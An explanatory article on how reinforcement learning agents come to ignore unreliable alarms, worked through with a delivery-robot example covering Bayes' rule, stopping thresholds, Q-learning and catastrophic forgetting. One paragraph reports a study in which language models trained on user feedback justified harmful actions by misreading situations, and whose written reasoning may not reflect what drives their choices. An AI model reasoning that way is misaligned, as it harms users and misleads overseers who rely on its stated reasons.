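# How reinforcement learning agents learn to ignore unreliable sensors and warnings

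## What does it mean for a learning agent to discount a sensor signal?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine tries actions, a program scores the results, and over many attempts the machine shifts towards the actions that scored well. Machines trained this way usually depend on sensors and alarms, some of which are often wrong. If most of an alarm's warnings have been false, training tends to weaken its effect on what the machine does, sometimes until it has none. This is often a reasonable response to an unreliable alarm, but it can lead to an accident when the alarm is right.

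Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. A drop sensor under its front edge sounds an alarm when the floor ahead seems to fall away. The alarm sounds before stairs, but it also sounds on polished floors, which cover much of the building. At first the robot often stops when it hears the alarm, takes a detour and delivers late. At other times it tries driving on, and nearly always delivers on time without incident. After many false alarms, it drives on whenever the alarm sounds. One day the alarm sounds at the top of a staircase, and the robot drives on and falls.

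Anyone who watches a recording of the fall will probably say, correctly, that the robot ignored the warning. But "ignored the warning" can mean several quite different things, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary.

### The parts of a learning agent

The *agent* is the program that steers the robot. An *observation* is what the sensors deliver to it at each moment, such as a camera image, a position, or an alarm that is on or off. *Actions* include stopping, turning and driving on. The *reward* is the score that follows an action. The designers might give points for each parcel delivered, subtract a few for each minute spent, and subtract many for a fall. The *policy* is the agent's learned rule for choosing actions based on observations. Training changes the policy, so the agent can learn to discount the drop sensor without anyone programming it to.

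Many agents choose their actions using *value estimates*, which are forecasts of the total future reward from taking a certain action in a certain situation. Our robot might have one estimate for stopping when the alarm sounds and another for driving on. After enough false alarms, the estimate for driving on is higher, so the robot drives on. An agent this simple doesn't need a separate record of the sensor's reliability, because the false alarms have already changed its value estimates.

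The word "discount" can be confusing here because reinforcement learning also uses it for future rewards. The *discount factor* is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after two steps counts as 8.1. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain that an agent with this discount factor values the future as if each step had a one-in-ten chance of ending the run.

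*Discounting a signal* means letting it change an agent's actions less than it would if it were reliable. This is separate from the discount factor, which sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. A robot with a very low discount factor could believe every alarm from its drop sensor and still drive on, because a fall several steps ahead would have little effect on its choice. If the discount factor were close to 1, the robot could give distant falls nearly full weight and still ignore the sensor. *Learned discounting* is discounting that comes from the agent's experience or training rather than from a rule that a designer wrote.

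### Readings are not the world

The robot observes an alarm rather than the stairs themselves, and the alarm looks the same on a polished floor as at the edge of a staircase. Researchers call this *partial observability*, meaning that the agent gets readings that depend on the state of the world but can't observe the state itself. Kaelbling and colleagues introduce the problem with an office robot to which a corridor sometimes looks like a corner and a T-junction like an L-junction. The naive policy reacts only to the latest reading, so the robot does the same thing in every place that looks the same, which they call "hardly a promising approach".

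A small example of theirs shows how memory helps. Four squares lie in a row, and the third from the left is the goal. The robot can detect the goal when it stands there, but the other three squares look identical. It starts on one of those three with equal probability. It then tries to move right, which works nine times in ten; otherwise it moves left, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. If it does not find the goal, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it tries to move right again and still does not find the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The sensor reading was the same after both moves, but by keeping track of its moves and readings, the robot has raised its probability of being in the fourth square from one third to about three quarters.

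That list of probabilities is called a *belief*. It gives the probability of each possible state of the world, given everything the agent has observed and done. If the agent computes it correctly, the rest of its history adds no information about the current state. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore split an agent into a state estimator, which keeps the belief up to date, and a policy, which turns the belief into an action. The split matters for the delivery robot because it can discount an alarm in either part. The estimator may barely raise the probability of stairs when the alarm sounds, or it may raise the probability sharply and the robot may still drive on because of its policy.

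Most reinforcement learning agents are not divided this neatly into two parts. In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) observe that engineers in aerospace and robotics routinely compute explicit beliefs, while mainstream reinforcement learning methods rarely do. These methods usually train a neural network on the history of observations and let the network form whatever summary of it earns reward.

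Such a summary can still function as a belief. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory called a hidden state from one step to the next, on simulated mazes and hill walks. They picked tasks in which they could also calculate the belief, exactly or approximately, and measured how much information the hidden state shared with it. During training, the hidden states came to carry more information about the parts of the belief that mattered for choosing well and less about the other parts. Networks that shared more information with the belief also tended to earn more reward. This correlation doesn't prove that the networks use a belief to choose their actions, but it does make it reasonable to say that a trained agent "believes" something, as long as the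 word means information in the network that is relevant to its actions. A delivery robot of this kind might have something close to "probably just polished floor" in its hidden state, though no engineer labelled that quantity and nobody can simply look it up.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Describing the drop sensor's accuracy takes two numbers, because a warning can go wrong in two ways. The alarm can stay silent when there are stairs, which is a *miss*, or sound when there are none, which is a *false alarm*. If it sounds when there are stairs, that is a *hit*. The *hit rate* is how often the alarm sounds when there is a hazard, and the *false alarm rate* is how often it sounds when there is none. A sensor that always sounded would have a perfect hit rate but would be useless, because its false alarm rate would also be 100%.

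The false alarm rate is the share of safe moments in which the alarm sounds, which can be very different from the share of alarms that are false. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a simulated office of 108 squares, two of which hold a coffee machine. The agent's coffee detector has a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%. When it fires, the probability that a coffee machine is there is only 65%, because so many squares have no coffee machine that even a 1% error rate among them produces about a third of all detections. Stairs are also rare in most buildings, so most of a robot's stair warnings can be false even when its sensor has a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate. Whether the robot should drive on after a warning depends on how likely the warning is to be true and how harmful a fall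 would be, which the next section works out.

### Four reasons for driving on

Go back to the recording of the fall. The alarm was sounding and the robot drove on. At least four different stories fit.

An agent that appears to ignore a signal may never have received it. A cable may have come loose, or the software may have dropped the message before it reached the policy. The light on a robot's casing can be flashing even though the policy that steers the robot has received no signal.

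An agent discounts a signal when it receives the signal but gives it little weight. The robot in the story did this with the alarm. It registered the alarm, but after so many false ones, the alarm no longer changed the robot's forecasts enough to make it stop.

Or the agent treated the alarm as probably true, but the expected penalty for a fall was not large enough to change its course. Perhaps the designers set that penalty too low, or the reward for punctual delivery too high. Acting against a warning while treating it as probably true is *deliberate disregard*, though the term need not imply malice or even awareness.

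The last possibility is that the agent was already set on its course and explained the warning away. This is *biased reasoning*, reading evidence selectively to favour what one is already doing. It requires an agent that reasons, such as a language model that writes out its reasoning before acting, rather than a robot that merely compares two value estimates. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that models that had learned from user feedback almost always justified harmful actions by appealing to the user's well-being, even when this meant misreading the situation. The researchers named the pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after a similar habit in people, and warned that the written reasoning may not be what drives the model's choice.

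Only one of these four robots is discounting its sensor as defined above. That robot would have learned to stop if its sensor had been reliable from the start. A perfect sensor would not keep the robot with the loose cable from falling, or the robot for which falls barely count, and it might not help the robot that finds an excuse for every alarm.

The first three stories closely resemble how people explain one another's movements. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people animations of a hungry student looking for a food truck. In one, he walks past a Korean truck, looks round a corner, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected a Mexican truck round the corner, though no Mexican truck appears in the scene.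 They inferred what he saw, believed and wanted together from his path. For the robot, the three corresponding unknowns are whether the alarm reached it, what probability it then assigned to stairs, and how heavily it weighted a fall.

Working backwards from behavior in this way often gives more than one possible explanation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, asked people to explain why a man had walked to one branch of a donut shop when another was nearer. Some wrote that he did not know about the nearer branch. Others thought he liked the farther one better, or that he had set out for a vegetarian café and gave in to temptation as he passed the donut shop.

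More footage would not necessarily settle the question. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that knowing what an agent would do in every situation is not enough to determine its goal. Behaviour depends on both a goal and a method of turning goals into actions, and some such method can produce any behaviour from any goal. For example, an agent that always picks the best option for its goal acts exactly like an agent with the opposite goal that always picks the worst. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second one, because it is about as simple as the first. An observer therefore needs other assumptions to infer the goal.

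They were trying to infer what humans want. An engineer with a broken robot is in a much better position, because the engineer has the reward function and can inspect the program. Gupta and colleagues point out that if the robot also computes an explicit belief, investigators can check after a failure whether the belief was wrong or the policy chose badly for some other reason, such as a badly specified objective. A log showing that the robot assigned stairs a low probability when it fell would be strong evidence against deliberate disregard. A later section covers tests for agents without such a log.

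### Discounting that stays fixed and discounting that adapts

It also matters when the robot learned to drive on despite the alarm. Suppose the manufacturer trained it in a test building full of polished floors, then froze the policy and shipped it. The alarm keeps the weight it had at the end of training. If a technician later fits a sensor that sounds only at stairs, the robot still treats the new alarm like the old one. A change in how reliable a signal is, for better or worse, is a *reliability shift*, and a fully frozen policy cannot adjust to it. A robot that keeps learning while it works can in principle learn to heed the new sensor, provided it still finds out which alarms were right.

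One agent can combine both arrangements. The agent that Parac and colleagues built keeps improving its policy with experience, but the error rates it assumes for each detector stay fixed. A closely related earlier model by Ghasemi and colleagues updates those rates as new information comes in. A recurrent network can change how it responds to a sensor even when its weights are frozen, because its hidden state still changes with each new observation. If its training included sensors that broke down and recovered, the network may start stopping at alarms again after a run of correct ones, without further training.

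## When is it right to ignore an unreliable warning?

It is right to ignore a warning when heeding it would lead to worse results, on average, than ignoring it. That depends on how likely the hazard is when the warning sounds, and on how much worse the hazard is than the precaution. For the delivery robot, a few fixed numbers are enough to work out both.

An *approach* is any moment when the robot must decide whether the floor ahead is safe. A drop lies ahead on 1 approach in 1,000. The drop sensor has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

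### How likely is a drop after an alarm?

Over 100,000 approaches, the robot meets 100 drops, and the alarm sounds at 95 of them. It also sounds on 4,995 of the 99,900 approaches where the floor is safe, for a total of 5,090 alarms. The *posterior*, the probability of a drop once the alarm has sounded, is therefore 95 divided by 5,090, or about 1.9%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result directly. The *base rate* in it is how often a drop lies ahead at all, here 0.001:

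posterior = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

= (0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

Before the alarm sounds, the odds of a drop are 1 to 999. The alarm is 19 times as likely to sound at a drop as on safe floor (95% against 5%), so hearing it multiplies the odds by 19, which makes them 19 to 999, or about 1 to 53. The alarm is strong evidence of a drop, but drops are so rare that one is still unlikely after it sounds. Silence lowers the chance of a drop to about 1 in 19,000 (5 of the 94,910 silent approaches).

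*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* points out that most warnings from car collision alarms are false too, because collisions are rare. An agent therefore needs an estimate of the base rate, which matters as much as the quality of the sensor. Parac and colleagues, whose agent applies Bayes' rule to its coffee detector, estimated the base rate from how often each event occurred in the simulated office.

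### Comparing a stop with a fall

A posterior of 1.9% doesn't yet tell the robot what to do. Suppose stopping costs 1 unit of lost time, whether or not there is a drop, and always prevents a fall. Driving on costs nothing if the floor is safe. The average loss from driving on after an alarm is then the posterior multiplied by the cost of a fall, and the robot should stop if that is more than 1. Put another way:

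stop if posterior > cost of stopping ÷ cost of a fall

The right-hand side is the *stopping threshold*. If a fall costs 30, perhaps because the robot is sturdy and the steps are low, the threshold is 3.3%. Driving on then loses 0.56 on average, less than the cost of a stop, so the robot is right to ignore the alarm. If a fall costs 1,000 and the sensor, the building and the probability of a drop stay the same, the threshold is 0.1%. Driving on then loses 18.7 on average, so ignoring the alarm is a bad mistake. The break-even cost of a fall is about 54.

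Weather forecasters have long used this rule to decide when a warning is worth acting on. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, by Roulston and Smith, applies it to Aesop's fable, in which villagers respond to two or three false alarms from a shepherd boy, then stay at home when the wolf comes. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, responding costs $60, while losing three sheep worth $200 each costs $600. The villagers should therefore respond whenever the probability of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as nine in ten such cries could be false. The paper suggests that the boy may have overestimated how rational the villagers were.

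If every alarm carries the same evidence, the rule is either to heed them all or to ignore them all. People often respond to only some of them. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reviews an experiment by Bliss and colleagues in which 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true. Most participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which is called *probability matching*. Only about a tenth followed the all-or-none strategy. A robot that loses 1,000 when it falls would do badly by matching. If it stopped at a random 1.9% of alarms, it would lose 18.3 per alarm on average, compared with 1 if it always stopped.

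The threshold assumes that only the average loss matters. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) considers how the choice changes if the aim is to avoid an unusually large total loss. His example is a month of daily forecasts of a hazard that occurs on 1 day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the damage. The forecaster can issue warnings more readily, which means more false alarms but fewer misses. A false alarm rate of 8% gives the lowest average loss, but a rate of 23% gives the best protection against large losses. An owner who could not afford to replace the robot might therefore reasonably want it to stop at alarms that it would ignore under the simple threshold.

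### When a warning is worth nothing

The table gives the total loss over 100,000 approaches, split by what the sensor does and by what the robot does in response.

| Cost of a fall | Sensor reading | Loss if the robot drives on | Loss if the robot stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Alarm (5,090 approaches) | 2,850 | 5,090 |
| 30 | Silence (94,910 approaches) | 150 | 94,910 |
| 1,000 | Alarm (5,090 approaches) | 95,000 | 5,090 |
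| 1,000 | Silence (94,910 approaches) | 5,000 | 94,910 |

When the penalty for a fall is 30, the robot loses less by driving on, whether or not the alarm sounds. Its total loss is 3,000, the same as if it had no sensor and always drove on. Heeding the alarm would raise the loss to 5,240. When the penalty is 1,000, the best plan is to stop when the alarm sounds and drive on otherwise, for a total loss of 10,090. Without a sensor, the robot would lose 100,000 whether it always stopped or always drove on.

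The *value of information* is how much seeing a signal before choosing lowers the expected loss. It is zero if no reading would change the best action. For the robot whose loss from a fall is 30, the drop sensor has zero value. An alarm is informative, since it raises the probability of a drop from 0.1% to 1.9%, but the increase is too small to change the robot's best action.

A signal can also be worthless because the hazard is too severe. If the penalty for a fall were more than about 19,000, even the small chance of a drop when the sensor is silent would justify stopping, so the robot would stop on every approach and again have no use for the sensor. The sensor helps only when the penalty is between about 54 and 19,000. According to CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, the value of a forecast, measured as a share of what a perfect forecast would save, is highest when the cost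 of protection divided by the loss equals the base rate. For the robot, that happens when the penalty is 1,000. Without the sensor, stopping and driving on are then equally good, so extra information helps the robot most. The sensor gives it 90% of the savings that a perfect one would.

### Why free evidence can't hurt an ideal agent

Even a very bad sensor can't leave an ideal agent worse off, on average, than no sensor at all. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that reasons by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. *Expected utility* is the average value of the results, weighted by their probabilities, so here maximising it means minimising the average loss. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper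 by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why it is better to use more evidence rather than less when betting on a horse.

The table contains the proof in miniature. Without the sensor, the robot has to choose one column and accept the losses in both rows for that fall cost. With the sensor, it can choose the cheaper entry in each row. The sum of the cheaper entries can't be more than the total of either column. If L(a, r) is the expected loss from action a, counting only the cases in which reading r occurs, then:

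sum over r of [min over a of L(a, r)] ≤ min over a of [sum over r of L(a, r)]

The two sides are equal if one action is best for every reading, as when the penalty for a fall is 30. Otherwise, the agent gains by using the evidence.

Good's theorem doesn't require the evidence to be reliable. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow give the example of a free tip about whether a horse will win. The listener may doubt the tipster, but listening can't lower the expected winnings as long as the listener has some opinion about how likely the horse is to win after each possible tip. If the tipster is usually wrong, the listener can bet the other way. The tip may still mislead the listener, because the theorem is about what the listener can expect before hearing it.

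Good's proof depends on several conditions, and some of them are easy to break:

- The evidence must be free in every sense. A robot that has to slow down to get a reading pays for it in time.
- Looking must not change the thing in question. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked whether he is sure it is dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check.
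- The agent must be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines someone who updates perfectly and then always picks the worst option. Such a person would have good reason to avoid evidence.
- The agent must have definite probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't carry over to agents whose beliefs or desires are imprecise.

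Ahmed and Salow add a stranger case, in which the observer can't tell exactly what the evidence is. Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose hand can point to any of 60 positions, and can tell where it points only to within one position either side. If it points to 53, they can't rule out 52 or 54. Two of those three positions are even, so the evidence favours "even", which is wrong. The evidence favours the wrong answer at every other position too, so a person offered bets on odd and even would do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute this account of the evidence, but argue that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on how that dispute is resolved.

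Of the conditions in Good's theorem, a trained robot is most likely to break the one that requires correct updating. The theorem applies to an agent that already knows how much weight to give each reading. A neural network that responds too strongly to a noisy sensor might do better without it.

### Lowering a signal's weight and deleting it

If the penalty for a fall is 30 and the robot is right to ignore its alarm, an engineer might decide to unplug the sensor. That would make no difference if the robot could only stop or drive on and had no other evidence, but it would start to matter as soon as the robot had other evidence to consider.

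Suppose the robot gets a second drop sensor with the same error rates, but built on a different principle so that the same floors don't fool both. If both alarms sound, each multiplies the odds of a drop by 19, raising them from 1:999 to 361:999. The probability of a drop is then about 27%, and the expected loss from driving on is about 8, so the robot should stop. If the engineer had unplugged the first sensor, the second alarm alone would have raised the probability to only 1.9%, and the robot would have driven on.

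Or suppose the robot can check the floor with its camera, for a penalty of 0.1, and the check is always right. Checking on every approach would lose more reward than it saved by preventing falls. After an alarm, though, the robot expects to lose 0.56 by driving on and only about 0.12 by checking and stopping if necessary. The alarm therefore justifies a check, even though it is too weak to justify stopping. Without the sensor, checking would never be worthwhile.

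People seem to use doubtful alarms in a similar way. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, participants who couldn't check alarms ignored many of them when no more than half were true. When participants could check alarms against other data, they ignored far fewer, although their workload from other tasks affected how they responded.

Lowering a signal's weight, unlike deleting it, lets an agent still act on the signal when other evidence points the same way, when an easy check becomes available, or when a fall would do more damage.

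### Weighting readings by their precision

An alarm is either on or off, but many sensors report a quantity, such as the distance to the floor. How much weight such a reading deserves depends on its *variance*, the average squared size of its random errors. The reading's *precision* is 1 divided by its variance. *Characterization of 2D precision and accuracy for combined visual-haptic localization*, a study of sight and touch, uses this quantity to measure reliability.

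The best way to combine two such readings is to weight each in proportion to its precision. Suppose a laser measures the floor at 10 cm below the robot's front edge, with a variance of 1, and a sonar measures it at 15 cm, with a variance of 4. The laser is four times as precise, so it gets a weight of 0.8 and the sonar gets 0.2. The combined estimate is 11 cm, with a variance of 0.8, so adding the less precise sonar reading improves on the laser alone.

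Robots often have to do this continuously, combining each new reading with a prediction based on earlier ones. A common method is the *Kalman filter*, which moves the prediction part of the way towards the reading. For a single quantity that the sensor measures directly, the fraction it moves, the *Kalman gain*, is:

K = P ÷ (P + R)

Here P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the sensor's errors. If the robot predicts 10 cm with a variance of 1 and the sonar reads 15 cm with a variance of 4, the gain is 0.2 and the new estimate is 11 cm, as before. If the sonar's variance were 99, the gain would be 0.01 and the estimate would barely change. The gain would never reach zero, however noisy the sonar became.

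People combine their senses in much the same way. In a 2002 experiment, four volunteers judged the height of a raised bar about 55 mm tall. They saw it as a pattern of dots on a three-dimensional display and felt it between finger and thumb through devices that simulated its surfaces. The experimenters first measured how precisely each volunteer judged the height by sight alone, at four levels of visual noise, and by touch alone. They used those measurements to predict how much weight each sense should get when the volunteers used both. They then made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm, which none of the volunteers noticed.

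The judgements closely matched the predictions. The volunteers relied mostly on sight when the picture was clear and more on touch as it became noisier. Their combined judgements were generally more precise than those from either sense alone. The noise level changed at random between trials and the volunteers received no feedback, so they must have adjusted the weight they gave each sense within each one-second presentation.

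*Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* states that the weighting rule assumes each source is right on average and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. A sonar that always reads 5 cm too high violates the first assumption, however steady its readings are. The weights also have to change with the circumstances, because the precision of sight and touch varies with the object and the viewing conditions. Similarly, the drop sensor should get more weight on carpet than on polished floor. A robot that gives it the same low weight everywhere will ignore good warnings on carpet.

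### Estimating reliability from outcomes

So far the robot has known the sensor's error rates. A robot in a real building might not, but it could keep count of how its alarms turn out and estimate the posterior directly, without knowing the base rate, the hit rate or the false alarm rate. Manzey and colleagues suggest that human operators can similarly learn from experience roughly how often an alarm is true, but not the technical properties behind that figure.

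Let q be the unknown probability that an alarm is true. Before hearing any alarms, the robot might treat every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a *uniform prior*. Each outcome then makes some values of q more plausible and others less. The result is a *Beta distribution*, a standard curve for describing uncertainty about a probability, and its average has a simple formula:

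estimate of q = (true alarms + 1) ÷ (all alarms + 2)

With no experience, the estimate is 1/2. After 10 false alarms and no true ones, it is 1/12, or about 8%. After 50 false alarms and no true ones, it is 1/52, or about 1.9%, almost exactly the posterior calculated with Bayes' rule from the sensor's real error rates.

If the penalty for a fall is 30, the robot should start driving on after 29 false alarms in a row, when its estimate falls to 1/31, just below the threshold of 1/30. If the penalty is 1,000, it would need 999 in a row. About 1 alarm in 54 from this sensor is true, so a run that long would practically never happen. By the same formula, Aesop's villagers seem to have stopped responding too soon. After two or three false cries, their estimate should have been 1/4 or 1/5, well above the 10% at which responding was worthwhile.

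Chance still affects whether a robot should ignore an alarm. In a large fleet of identical robots that have each heard 50 alarms, about 39% would have had no true alarms, and another 37% would have had exactly one. A robot with one true alarm estimates q at 2/52, or 3.8%. If the penalty for a fall is 30, that robot should stop at the next alarm, while a robot with no true alarms should drive on. Both decisions follow correctly from the robots' experience, and the difference between them isn't evidence of how much either robot "cares" about falling.

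The estimate depends on three assumptions. The alarms must be independent cases, and 50 alarms on the same stretch of polished corridor are closer to one case than to 50. The alarm's reliability must also stay the same. Stephenson makes similar assumptions about hazards but warns that neither always holds, because base rates are roughly constant only over fairly short periods and extreme days come in runs during a heat wave. Finally, the robot must find out whether each alarm was true, which it can't do if it turns back every time the alarm sounds.

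## How does trial and error teach an agent to ignore a warning?

The delivery robot can use *Q-learning*, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods, to learn its value estimates for stopping at an alarm and for driving on. It takes only a few outcomes to determine which estimate is higher, and they can easily produce the wrong ranking.

### Q-learning on the delivery robot

Q-learning keeps a value estimate for every action in every situation. After each action, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what actually happened. Schuitema, Caarls and colleagues, in *The Effects of Large Disturbances on On-Line Reinforcement Learning*, set out the rule, which in words is:

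new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + discount factor × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate)

The *step size* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single outcome moves the estimate. The bracket is the *prediction error*, the gap between what the robot forecast and what it got. To keep the arithmetic short, treat each alarm as a separate decision whose consequences are over before the next one. The term for the next situation then drops out:

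new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate)

Let the step size be 0.1. The reward is −1 for stopping, 0 for driving on safely and −1,000 for falling. Both estimates start at 0.

Suppose the robot stops at its first alarm. The estimate for stopping becomes 0 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0) = −0.1. Driving on is still at 0, so a *greedy* robot, one that always picks the action with the higher estimate, drives on at the next alarm. If that alarm is false, the reward is 0, which matches the estimate for driving on, so the estimate stays at 0 and doesn't change with further false alarms. If the robot occasionally tries stopping anyway, the estimate for stopping falls to −0.19, then −0.27, and eventually settles at −1, the actual reward for stopping, so driving on still has the higher estimate.

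The false alarms had surprisingly little effect here. The robot began to ignore the alarm after one stop, because stopping had already lost it some reward and driving on had not. With the same penalty, the robot in the previous section that counted its alarms would have needed 999 false ones in a row before driving on. That robot started by assuming that half of all alarms are true, whereas starting the estimate for driving on at 0 amounts to assuming that none are.

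That assumption can last for quite a while. Each alarm has a 1.9% chance of being true, so for about 15% of robots that always drove on, the first 100 alarms would all be false. These robots would still estimate the value of driving on as 0, when the true average is −18.7. If the manufacturer ended training at that point, it would ship them with a policy that ignores the alarm, and their records would contain no sign of the mistake.

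### What one fall does

When a fall happens, the estimate for driving on drops to 0 + 0.1 × (−1,000 − 0) = −100. Each safe pass after that moves the estimate a tenth of the way back to 0.

| What has happened so far | Estimate for driving on | Estimate for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 |
| One stop | 0 | −0.1 |
| 100 false alarms ignored | 0 | −0.1 |
| 43 more stops, as experiments | 0 | −0.99 |
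| One fall | −100 | −0.99 |
| 22 safe passes after the fall | −9.8 | −0.99 |
| 44 safe passes after the fall | −0.97 | −0.99 |

It takes 44 safe passes before the robot's estimate for driving on is again higher than the one for stopping. A greedy robot never makes those passes, because it compares −100 for driving on with −1 for stopping, stops at every alarm from then on, and so never gets the experience that would change the −100.

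With a penalty of 1,000, the robot is right to stop, though it overestimates the loss from driving on more than fivefold. With a penalty of 30, it should drive on, but one fall takes its estimate to −3. That is below −1, so the robot stops at every alarm and loses 1 each time, when driving on would lose only 0.56 on average. Eleven safe passes would bring the estimate back above −1.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. They argued that people and organisations seem averse to risk and novelty because anyone who repeats what has worked, whatever their attitude to risk, will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are.

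A learner who overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, but one who underrates it stays away and doesn't find out. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the same bias arises when the learner merely samples a poor-looking option less often. In his example, a learner draws two payoffs from a bell curve centred on zero, then draws ten more if their average is positive and only one more otherwise. Because ten more draws correct a lucky start better than one more draw corrects an unlucky start, the final estimate averages −0.14 across learners rather than 0, and about 59% of learners end up below zero.

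Denrell proved that the bias also affects learners that use the robot's simplified update rule, which gives recent outcomes more weight. Ideal Bayesian learners' beliefs are right on average across all learners, but in the case he analysed, most of these learners still end up with beliefs that are too low.

Slower learning helps, according to Denrell and March. Suppose the robot's penalty for a fall is 30, its estimate for stopping has already settled at −1, and the step size is 0.01. A fall now lowers the estimate for driving on only to −0.3, so the robot keeps driving on, which is correct. But they warn that slower learning also makes learners persist with bad options. If the penalty were 80, the first fall would lower the estimate to −0.8 and the robot would again drive on, although doing so loses about 1.5 per alarm, compared with 1 for stopping.

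The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is *exploration*, which means making the agent act at random now and then. If the robot picks at random at one alarm in ten, it will drive on at one in twenty. The 44 passes would then take about 880 alarms, with a 56% chance that at least one pass ends in another fall. Exploration also doesn't remove the bias. *Epsilon-greedy* learners choose the option with the highest estimate, except for a small share of random choices. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) proves that, given a certain payoff and a gamble with the same average, such learners come to favour the certain one. They update their estimate for the gamble only when they choose it, so when the estimate is low, they rarely choose the gamble and the estimate tends to stay low. The proof requires gains and losses to be symmetric, which isn't true of a fall, and the aversion to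 risk was weaker in simulations without that symmetry. Still, stopping is the certain option for the robot, so this kind of learner tends to become too cautious after a fall.

### Only ignoring an alarm reveals whether it was true

A robot that drives on after an alarm finds out within seconds whether there was a drop, but if it turns back, it usually learns nothing about the alarm unless it has some other way to look. It can therefore go on wrongly heeding the alarm indefinitely, but if it wrongly ignores the alarm and keeps learning, it will be corrected by a fall, after 54 alarms on average.

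The correction also depends on the robot learning from the fall. Schuitema and colleagues studied rare, large disturbances in a simulated two-legged walker that was learning to walk. They gave the walker either a false reading of its hip angle or a push, on average once every 50 time steps. The false readings made almost no difference to learning. Each one causes one poorly chosen action and two wrong updates, which largely cancel in the version of the method the researchers used, and it doesn't physically disturb the walker. The pushes seriously impaired learning because the updates treated their effects as results of the walker's latest action. When they skipped the learning update after each push, performance recovered.

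Filtering out outliers was sensible for a walker that somebody shoves, but it would be a terrible idea for the delivery robot. The robot's falls are also rare and large, so the filter might well remove them, and they are its only evidence that the alarm matters.

Even a robot that keeps learning from its falls soon forgets them if its step size is fixed. If an engineer makes the robot drive on at every alarm, with a penalty of 1,000 for a fall, its estimate of the value of driving on drops by about 100 at each fall and then recovers. About two-fifths of the time, the last fall is far enough back that driving on looks better than stopping.

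*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) gives a more extreme case. One action always earns 1. The other earns 5 for its first 800 uses, loses 10 for the next 800, and keeps alternating, for an average of −2.5. Ameloot simulated Q-learning with a step size of 0.25, trying the two actions alternately. The estimated value of the second action rose and fell with each run of outcomes and never settled.

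His alternative is to flag an action as dangerous the first time it does harm and never choose it again. This method never discards a way of behaving that always avoids harm. The delivery robot would remember its falls this way, but its sensor misses 5% of drops, so it would eventually also fall when the alarm was silent. It would then flag driving on when the alarm is silent as well, and would stop delivering parcels.

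### Forgetting a catastrophe

So far the robot has kept a separate entry for each situation in a table. Most modern agents instead use a neural network, which uses the same adjustable weights for every situation. The robot can then forget what it learned about stairs even if it never drives past another alarm, because training on ordinary corridors keeps changing the weights that stored that lesson.

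In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, first posted in 2016, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) describe how this leads to repeated accidents. They studied the *deep Q-network*, or DQN, which uses a neural network for Q-learning and trains it on a store of past experiences. An agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops adding examples of it to the store. New examples replace or outnumber the old ones, the network forgets what it learned from them, and the agent repeats the catastrophe. A bigger penalty doesn't solve this, because the penalty disappears from the data along with the catastrophe.

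One simple demonstration is a game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill and moves left or right in small, slightly random steps. Higher positions earn more reward, but going too far right means falling off the edge. A good policy turns back near the top. A deep Q-network (DQN) quickly learned to avoid the edge, but it later began moving right wherever it was and kept falling off periodically throughout training. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, the DQN also kept failing at a constant rate.

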